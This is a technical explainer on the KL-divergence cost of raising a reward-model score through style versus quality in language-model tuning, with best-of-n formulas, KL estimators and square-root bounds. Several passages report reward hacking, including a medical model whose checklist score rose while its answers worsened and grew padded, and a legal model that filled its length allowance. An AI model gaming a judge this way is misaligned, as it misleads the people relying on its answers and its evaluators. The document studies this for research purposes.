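# The KL cost of raising a reward through style and through quality

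## What it means for a feature to be cheap to change

Companies that build chat assistants usually tune a language model by collecting people's choices between pairs of answers, training a second model to predict those choices, and adjusting the first model until its answers score higher. The score may rise because the answers have become more accurate or useful, or because they have become longer or gained headings, bullet points and a confident tone that the second model scores highly. Either change shifts the probabilities the language model gives to possible answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, shows the size of that shift. Many researchers hold that raising the score through style takes less KL divergence than raising it through quality, which is a claim about probabilities that they can check.

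### The policy and its score

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws a response at random from that distribution. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The reference policy is the model before optimisation, usually a version that already follows instructions.

The scoring model goes by the name of reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. The reward model gives each response a single number $r$, and training adjusts those numbers so that the gap between them predicts the annotators' choices, through the formula

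$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparison. Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Some developers instead have a general-purpose language model grade the answers, often against a checklist. "Judge" here refers to either arrangement.

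The proxy reward, or score, is the judge's number, which the optimiser works to raise. Gold reward is the real quality that the score stands in for, and it can't be observed directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The paper trained smaller reward models on this model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against a small model while tracking the policy's score under the large one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The gold model is also a learned judge, so if it overrates long answers, the experiment counts padding as quality.

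One of the two rewards can rise while the other falls sharply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a checklist as the reward. The model's score on a standard medical checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

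### KL divergence with two responses

Suppose a prompt admits only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy picks each of them half the time. Tuning then shifts the policy to A nine times in ten. KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37.$$

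The KL is in nats because it uses natural logarithms; in base 2, the same quantity would be 0.53 bits. An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. A policy that always chooses A has a KL of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum when the two responses start out equally likely.

If A were instead rare, appearing once in a hundred draws from the reference policy, raising it to the same nine in ten would take at least 3.8 nats of KL, about ten times as much. The least KL needed for the change depends on how common A already was, even though A itself is the same. The whole argument that style takes little KL to change depends on this.

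A response that the reference policy could never produce has an infinite KL penalty, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) concludes that training with a KL penalty can therefore only reweight responses that the original model could already produce. Language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty is very large rather than infinite.

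KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Researchers in this field usually average over the new policy, and Lambert notes that the divergence then rises sharply when the new policy puts probability where the reference policy had little. Giving up something the reference policy used to do adds comparatively little.

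### Best-of-n and the exponential tilt

The simplest way to raise a score is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy, has the judge score them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the reference policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

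KL-penalised training does change the weights. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the mean score less a charge of $\beta$ points per nat. (The medical run above had no such charge.) On paper the problem has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$, and divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities again add up to one:

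$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}.$$

This reweighted distribution is the exponential tilt. Lambert derives it by rewriting the objective, for any policy $\pi$, as $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ is the tilt, so the tilt uniquely maximizes the objective. No policy at the same KL from the reference can have a higher mean score, because it would then beat the tilt on the objective. In the two-response example, if A scores one point above B, a $\lambda$ of 2.2 produces the split of 0.9 and 0.1.

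Real training only approximates the tilt, often loosely. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights step by step, used far more KL than best-of-n to reach comparable results. They also point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising the score. A training run therefore usually uses more KL than its result requires.

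A KL budget is the most KL an optimised policy may use per response, or the amount it turns out to have used. Gold reward at first rises roughly as the square root of the budget, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it later falls.

### Why style ought to be cheap

The tilt has no term for why a response received its score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a short proof that two responses with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference policy, however strong the optimisation, because the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

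Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 79 percent of the time, a padded one 20 percent and a better one 1 percent. The judge gives one point to the padded and better answers and none to the ordinary one. Tilting the policy with $\lambda = 3$ raises the mean score from 0.21 to 0.84, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference. The tilted policy gives the padded answer 80 percent of the time and the better one 4 percent. Padding accounts for about 95 percent of the gain in score, although the judge scores padded and better answers equally.

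The argument that changing style takes little KL divergence therefore holds for real reference policies only if surface features vary widely among a model's ordinary responses to the same prompt and much better answers are rare.

There is direct evidence of how much length varies. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) drew ten responses per prompt from 13 open models on seven sets of prompts. The standard deviation of length among responses to one prompt averaged between 7 and 45 percent of the mean length, depending on the model and the prompts. At a middling 25 percent, answers that average 400 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If lengths follow a bell curve, about one draw in six already exceeds 500 tokens, so a policy can raise its average length just by giving those long answers more often. At 7 percent,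 though, a 500-token answer is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and lengthening answers to that point is no longer a small change.

The rarity of good answers is harder to pin down because it depends so much on the question. Researchers who work on hard problems with checkable answers often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) explains that a model may fail a difficult question on a single attempt and still have the correct reasoning somewhere in its output distribution. If a model needs many attempts, right answers are rare and making them reliable takes a lot of KL. If it is already right nine times in ten, making it always right takes only about 0.1 nats, but there is little room left to improve. The KL needed to raise quality therefore varies, and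 the claim that style needs less KL than quality is at best true of some questions and some improvements.

Most of the literature asserts that surface features are cheap to change but does not measure the cost. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey how models raise a score without doing the task. They write that optimisation favours surface features because producing them is "cheaper than improving latent reasoning", and they describe verbosity as a low-cost pathway to high scores. They give no figure in nats for either claim, and elsewhere in the survey they mean computational cost.

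*Better Call Reward* (2026) concludes that when the appearance of quality is easy to measure and quality itself is not, over-optimisation "will route directly through the surface features". Its experiment used a reward made of surface features. A model trained on yes-or-no legal questions filled its length allowance and stopped reaching the line where the answer should go. Because the model could not have raised this reward through quality, the result cannot show that raising a reward through style takes less KL than raising it through quality.

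*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to the argument from probabilities. Under its checklist, a correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated can earn the same credit. The reminder comes "almost free from pre-training", while the decision needs clinical reasoning that the model does not reliably have. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not as a proof of what an optimiser will do. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how many nats separate the reminder from the decision.

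### Costs that are not KL

Part of the difficulty is that "cheap" has other meanings, which can point the opposite way.

Computing is the obvious cost besides KL. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 1,000 responses, at about 6 nats, and then with up to 60,000, at about 10, so 60 times as many samples raised the KL by only two thirds. Long answers also take more computing to generate, so padding that adds very little KL can be the more expensive option for whoever pays for the hardware.

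The number of training steps is also a poor guide to how much KL a change requires. With no KL penalty, the same researchers found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run about quadruples the KL. Lambert notes that a stronger penalty can also mean more steps to reach the same KL. If answers get longer in the first hour of a run, that tells us something about the optimiser and its settings, but not how much KL the added length requires.

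People most often confuse KL cost with the rate at which the judge rewards a feature. In a check of 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, *PIKA* (2025) found a correlation of 0.31 between length and score. The longest candidate won on 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, so this judge mildly favoured length. These figures don't measure how far a policy would have to move to produce longer responses.

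*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is informative in the same limited way. It altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had them scored again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice took off only 0.9, less than the roughly one point by which a paraphrase alone could shift the score. These results are alarming as a description of the judge, but calculating the KL needed to add such items also requires knowing how often the model names them unprompted. An optimiser with a limited KL budget responds to the points gained per nat, so it spends little of that budget on a feature the judge barely rewards, even if changing the feature takes little KL.

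Anyone with a tuned model, its reference policy and a judge can first ask how far, in nats of KL, tuning moved the model from the reference. The next question is how much KL a given increase in length or quality would have needed at minimum. Those minimums let one ask how much of the total KL went to style and how much to quality. The last question, which matters most in practice, is at what KL to stop tuning, because beyond that point another nat will raise the score without improving the answers.

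## Computing how much KL a policy has spent

For best-of-n, the KL depends only on n, as long as no two responses tie. A trained policy has no such formula, so measuring its KL requires sampling its responses.

### Best-of-n without ties

A response's score rank $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores never tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from the reference policy, so its density is 1.

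The winner of n draws lies below $u$ only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the winner's density, $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at position $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. With n = 4, the best response becomes four times as likely and the median response becomes half as likely.

KL is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of that factor:

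$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du.$$

Integration by parts turns the last integral into $\left[u^n\ln u\right]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{n-1}du$. The bracket vanishes at both ends and the remaining integral is $1/n$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
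| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

For large n the subtracted term is close to 1, so $n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$. Five nats take about 400 draws.

The calculation does not depend on which score ranks the answers. Keeping the longest of 16 answers uses 1.84 nats, as does keeping the most accurate, provided neither ranking has ties. The two selections can differ only in how much they raise length or accuracy for that KL.

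### Ties and repeated answers

Accuracy rankings usually do have ties. Suppose the judge only passes or fails an answer, and the reference policy passes half the time. The best of 16 fails only if all 16 draws fail, which has a chance of one in 65,536. The pass rate therefore rises from one half to almost one, and the KL is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes that start out equally likely. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

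*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In published curves of score against best-of-n KL, the policy therefore reached each score with at most the reported KL.

With a pass/fail score the exact figure is easy to get. If the reference policy passes with probability $p$, best-of-n passes with probability $q = 1-(1-p)^n$, and

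$$\mathrm{KL} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The correction is large for hard questions too. With a pass rate of 1 percent and n = 16, the selected answer passes 15 percent of the time and the KL is 0.27 nats. In the other 85 percent of cases, all sixteen answers fail and best-of-n returns a random failure. The correction matters when comparing style with quality because judges often mark correctness as pass or fail, while length takes hundreds of values. Applying the standard formula to both will overstate the KL from selecting for correctness.

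*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound using an exponential random variable, whose density is $e^{-x}$. Applying some non-decreasing function to this variable can produce any distribution of scores. Because the function preserves order, the highest of n scores has the same distribution as the function applied to the largest of n exponentials. The KL between the largest of n exponentials and a single one is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is the integral above with $u = 1-e^{-x}$. The proof then uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that passing two random variables through the same function never increases the KL between them. A function that sends many inputs to one output, as a pass/fail score does, erases differences and usually lowers the KL, which is why the bound can be slack.

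The formula is exact only if the score is continuous and gives every response a different value. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the formula is never exact for it. The error is often negligible. For scores without ties, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the chance that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. If that chance is one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.0005 nats at n = 16. At n = 1,000 the bound is 2 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. With Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", they found it already loose at n of about 20.

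Their proposed replacement uses one extra number, the probability $\varepsilon$ that the reference policy gave to the winning response:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The estimate reduces to the standard formula when $n\varepsilon$ is tiny and approaches $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the KL of a policy that always gives that one response, when $n\varepsilon$ is large. If the winner of 16 draws is an answer that the reference policy gives 30 percent of the time, the estimate is about 1.2 nats. In practice one averages the estimate over many winners.

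In their tests, on artificial distributions and on a few prompts to Gemma, the average estimate stayed close to the true KL. Individual estimates can vary widely when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some batches. They conjecture, without proof, that the average never falls below the true KL, and they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. The estimator also assumes that different responses have different scores. For long answers with a pass/fail score, each answer has a tiny $\varepsilon$, so the estimator again returns 1.84 nats at n = 16, and the pass-rate formula is the one to use.

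A related procedure keeps drawing responses until one meets a fixed score threshold. Beirami and colleagues give its KL as exactly $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the chance that a single draw meets the threshold. If one response in a hundred meets it, the KL is 4.6 nats. If the first success comes on draw $M$, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{M-1}$ equals the KL on average, so it gives an estimate that doesn't require knowing $w$.

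### Trained policies: a sum over tokens

A trained policy writes one token at a time, and its probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

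Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and both policies are also conditioned on the prompt. The second form replaces each sampled term with its average over all possible next tokens. So the KL over whole responses is the sum of the next-token KLs along a response, averaged over responses.

The sum has to include the marker that ends a response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) includes it in its version of the sum, which is for two models with the same tokens and the same stopping rule. This matters in a study of length. Suppose the reference policy stops after the first paragraph half the time and the tuned policy carries on nine times in ten. That decision contributes 0.37 nats, and a script that skips the end marker can miss most of it.

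The responses must come from the tuned policy. Adding up the next-token KLs along stored answers from the reference policy gives a different quantity. Suppose the reference policy opens with a heading 1 percent of the time, the tuned policy does so 90 percent of the time, and after a heading the two differ by a further 5 nats. The choice of opening contributes 3.8 nats whichever policy writes the responses. The text after the heading contributes 4.5 nats when the tuned policy writes them, but only 0.05 when the reference policy does, because the reference policy rarely opens with a heading.

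Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a measurement of this second kind in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They steered a 1.2-billion-parameter model by adding optimised vectors to its internal state just before each token. Along reference-policy text of up to 512 tokens, they measured 47.5 nats for their own method and 303.9 for a competing one. They point out that these numbers are not the KL of the whole response. The gap is wide enough that the ranking of the two methods is probably reliable, but the 47.5 is not comparable to a best-of-n figure.

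### Choosing an estimator

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners estimate the expectation from samples. The simplest estimator, k1, averages the log ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over sampled responses. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true KL, but it is noisy, and a small sample can even give a negative estimate. Two alternatives are meant to reduce the noise. The k2 estimator averages half the square of the log ratio. The k3 estimator adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1$ to each log ratio before averaging. The added term has mean zero and keeps each averaged value from being negative.

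On the two-response policy with KL 0.37 from the previous section, which picks A nine times in ten where the reference policy is evenly split, a single draw gives:

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

k2 is less noisy but has the wrong mean. Up to 46 draws its typical error is still smaller than that of k1, and after that the bias dominates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, saw the same pattern in a small simulation, where the squared estimator did well with few samples and then stopped improving.

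The evidence on k3 conflicts. In Tang and Munos's simulation, it had a lower error than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the opposite on an actual language model. They tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They trace k3's noise to negative reviews, which the reference policy readily writes and the tuned policy almost never does, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ becomes very large. They attribute k3's lower mean to numerical instability.

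k3 can mislead even when the arithmetic is perfect, as a smaller case shows. Suppose the reference policy gives response B half the time and the tuned policy gives it one time in a thousand. The true KL is 0.69. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 100 responses from the tuned policy contains no B, and k3 then returns 0.19. A policy that has almost stopped giving short answers is in the same position, so k3 can badly understate the KL of the change that a study of style is meant to measure. Amini and colleagues computed the ratio for whole responses. Training libraries usually compute k3 for each token and add up the results, which keeps the ratios less extreme, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes that version as less noisy than k1. For a measurement after training, k1 seems safer than k3.

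An estimate based on the second form of the sum above is usually better than either. It uses sampled responses but computes the next-token KL at each position exactly, over the whole vocabulary. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate stays unbiased, can't go negative, and needs only the next-token probabilities that both models already compute. In the film-review test, this method cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

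This estimator can have higher variance than k1. Amini and colleagues offered a proof that it never does, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the three original authors, gives a counterexample. Averaging out the next token reduces the variance at each position taken alone, but positions are correlated. If a token with a low log ratio tends to lead into text with high ones, the two partly cancel in k1, and averaging out the first removes the cancellation.

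The failures are uncommon. Re and colleagues found k1 less noisy than the exact next-token version on 1.5 percent of 4,096 prompts, though on 12.3 percent of those for Tülu-3, an open chat model. A weighted mix of the two estimates, with the weight fitted to the samples, removed most of the added noise. On average, the exact version had 86 percent of k1's variance for GPT-2, 77 percent for Tülu-3, 32 percent for Gemma-2, and only 6 to 11 percent between consecutive training rounds of Gemma-2. It therefore reduces variance most when the policy has moved least.

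This noise is not a serious obstacle. A standard deviation of 0.16 nats for an average over 512 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for the log ratio of a single response, so averaging over around 1,300 responses reduces the standard error to 0.1 nats.

A policy's KL from the reference policy has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the penalty setting in the training script. Tang and Munos showed that if the code differentiates k1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero, so the run has no actual KL penalty. Shah and colleagues tried this on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and saw unstable training at several penalty strengths. They also show that putting k3 in the loss, as is usual in GRPO (a popular method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other), gives a biased gradient too, although training stayed stable. Two runs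 with the same $\beta$ in their settings can therefore end up at quite different distances from the reference policy.

### Nats per token and nats per response

Training logs often show KL per token. If that figure is 0.033 and the average response is 385 tokens long, the KL per response is 0.033 × 385, or about 12.7 nats. By the rule for large n, best-of-n would need roughly 890,000 draws to reach the same KL. It would also raise the score more, since reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same gain.

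A small per-token KL is easy to misread because it adds up over a response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives a bound on the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two independent responses from the same policy. This average can differ between two policies by at most the square root of the total KL. Above one nat, the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. At 0.033 nats per token, a response passes one nat after about 30 tokens.

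Longer answers make this problem worse because each extra token adds a term to the sum. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that answers from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a standard chat benchmark under ordinary GRPO. At a constant KL per token, that growth would double the KL per response without changing the logged per-token value. KL per token can even fall while the total rises. If answers go from 400 tokens with 12 nats to 800 tokens with 16, because the extra text is predictable once the policy has started on it, KL per token drops from 0.03 to 0.02 while the total rises by a third. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, describes longer sequences as accumulating disproportionately more KL, in which case assuming a constant KL per token would underestimate the total.

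There is a decent reason to average KL over tokens during training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) explains that a penalty on the summed KL grows with the length of the answer and can push a model toward short outputs, while a penalty on the average doesn't. But dividing by length means that a nat in an 800-token answer adds half as much to the penalty as a nat in a 400-token answer. Writing more therefore reduces the penalty per nat, so a policy that pads its answers may do so partly because of the averaging and partly because of the judge.

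Converting KL per token to KL per response also requires knowing how the logged value was averaged. Multiplying it by the mean response length works if the average pools all tokens, but not if it is taken within each response first and then across responses. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a KL of 10 nats, and another has 700 tokens and a KL of 14 nats. The mean is 12 nats per response. Averaging within each response first gives 0.06 nats per token, and multiplying that by the mean length of 400 tokens gives 24 nats.

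### What a KL report has to state

A single number labelled "KL" is close to useless for comparing two runs. At a minimum, a reader needs the following.

- The direction, written out as a formula. The word "reverse" won't do, because Shah and colleagues use it for KL(policy ‖ reference) and Tang and Munos for KL(reference ‖ policy). For best-of-n, Mroueh gives the second as at most $n - 1 - \ln n$. At n = 16 that is 12.2 nats, against 1.84 for the first.
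- The unit: nats or bits, and per response or per token. The 12.7 nats above are 18.3 bits. A per-token figure needs the mean length and the method of averaging beside it.
- Which checkpoint served as the reference policy. Re and colleagues measured the third training round of Gemma-2 against both the original model and the second round, and those are different questions.
- The prompts, how many there were, and the spread across them. KL is an average over prompts, and a policy may barely move on factual questions while it rewrites its essays.
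- The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities below 1 and flattens them above 1, and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. If the responses come from a temperature of 0.7 and the log ratios from the unmodified probabilities, the average is not the KL of either policy.
- The length limit. Re and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens, which is fine for comparing estimators. A study of lengthening that did the same would cut off the very text whose KL it set out to count.
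- The estimator and a standard error.

Re and colleagues give a nearly ideal example of how to compute a policy's KL. They use 512 prompts per comparison, sample at temperature 1, discard no tokens, state the length limit, and name both models in every pair.

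## Why the score grows with the square root of KL

A policy's KL limits how far tuning can have moved the average of any measurable property of its responses. If the property has spread $\sigma$ among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a policy at $K$ nats can have raised or lowered its mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, if answer length has a spread of 100 tokens, 2 nats can add at most 200 tokens to the average answer, and adding 400 takes at least 8 nats. The limit applies to both the judge's score and gold reward, whichever the optimiser was trying to raise.

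### Deriving the limit

Let $r$ be the quantity, $\mu$ its mean under the reference policy, and $g$ the amount by which a new policy raises that mean. The condition on the tails is that, for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{t(r-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Statisticians call such a quantity sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. The two sides are equal for a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$.

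The proof starts from the identity that Lambert used to derive the exponential tilt, with any function $f$ of the response in place of $\lambda r$. If $\pi_f$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^f$, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^f\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only make the right side larger. What remains is the variational inequality:

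$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le K + \ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^f\right].$$

Now choose $f = t(r-\mu)$ with $t$ positive. The left side becomes $tg$, and the tail condition caps the logarithm at $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$g \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so the tightest limit comes from the $t$ that minimizes the right side. Setting the derivative $-K/t^2 + \sigma^2/2$ to zero gives $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Each term then equals $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. In the length example at 2 nats, $t$ is 0.02 and each term is 100 tokens, so the limit is 200 tokens. Halving or doubling $t$ gives a valid but looser limit of 250 tokens. Applying the same argument to $-r$ gives the same limit for a fall in the score.

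The result is older than its use on language models. Russo and Zou (2015, *How much does your data exploration overfit?*) proved it for an analyst who looks at the data before deciding which result to report. On average, the reported estimate overstates the truth by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ measures in nats how much the choice depended on the data. Mroueh applied the argument to tuned policies and pointed out that a better algorithm can't exceed the limit, because $\sigma$ comes entirely from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues use the same steps and add a second limit, which depends on how much preference data the judge was trained on.

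With many prompts, $\sigma$ must be the spread within a prompt. Pooling all the responses would include the difference between a one-line fact and an essay, which no policy can exploit, and the limit would be too high. If the spread varies across prompts, $\sigma$ is its root mean square and $K$ is the average KL. Suppose length has a spread of 50 tokens on half the prompts and 150 on the other half. At an average of 2 nats, the limit on the increase in mean length is 224 tokens. A policy that uses 2 nats on every prompt can gain at most 200 tokens. To gain 224, it must use 0.4 nats on each prompt in the first half and 3.6 on each prompt in the second.

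### How close the tilt and best-of-n come

When the reference policy's scores follow a bell curve, the exponential tilt reaches the limit exactly. The density of the scores is proportional to $e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$. Multiplying by $e^{\lambda r}$ and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \lambda r = -\frac{(r-\mu-\lambda\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The result is the same bell curve moved up by the gain, $g = \lambda\sigma^2$, with its width unchanged. The logarithm of new over old probability is $\lambda r - \lambda\mu - \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and its average under the moved curve is the KL, $K = \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives $g = \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Only the scores need to follow a bell curve. The responses themselves can be irregular, as text usually is, because the tilt depends on a response only through its score.

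Best-of-n does slightly worse. For a bell-curve score, the expected gain is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws:

| n | KL in nats | Gain in spreads | Limit in spreads | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

The tilt would produce the same gain as best-of-16 with 1.56 nats instead of 1.84. Russo and Zou note that the limit becomes exact for the largest of very many Gaussian draws, so the remaining gap closes slowly as $n$ grows. The comparison needs the KL formula from the previous section, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With the cruder $\ln n$, best-of-16 would seem to reach only 75 percent of its limit.

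The fixed-threshold rule from the previous section is less efficient. With the threshold at the top 1 percent, it gains 2.67 spreads at a KL of 4.6 nats, which is 88 percent of the limit. Beirami and colleagues found the same ranking when they plotted win rate, the chance of beating a reference response, against KL. Best-of-n came close to the optimum and did better than the threshold rule.

Best-of-n can do much worse when the scores look nothing like a bell curve. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and they score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 gains 0.15 points at 0.42 nats, while a tilt at the same KL gains 0.23. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it uses some of its KL to promote the middle response over the worst one, which raises the score very little.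 In this example, best-of-n approaches the tilt only at around n = 50. The paper proposes picking among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, which approaches the tilt as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that drawing n from a Poisson distribution also helps, bringing best-of-n numerically close to the optimal tilt.

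### From a limit to a price

Read the other way round, the limit gives the least KL that a given gain requires:

$$K \ge \frac{g^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Raising the mean reward by one standard deviation, $\sigma$, requires at least 0.5 nats of KL. Raising it by two requires at least 2 nats, and by three at least 4.5, so doubling the gain $g$ quadruples the minimum KL. The additional KL needed per unit of gain is the derivative, $g/\sigma^2$, which starts at zero and rises linearly with $g$.

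At the reference policy, the rate at which KL rises with the score is therefore zero in every direction, including those where a large gain requires a lot of KL. Suppose the score can rise through either of two features, one that makes it vary by 1 point among ordinary responses and another that makes it vary by a quarter of a point. Raising the score by a tenth of a point takes 0.005 nats through the first feature and 0.08 through the second, and neither amount would matter in practice. Raising it by a full point takes 0.5 nats through the first and 8 through the second. KL grows faster with the score when the spread is smaller, and a feature with a quarter of the spread requires sixteen times the KL for the same gain.

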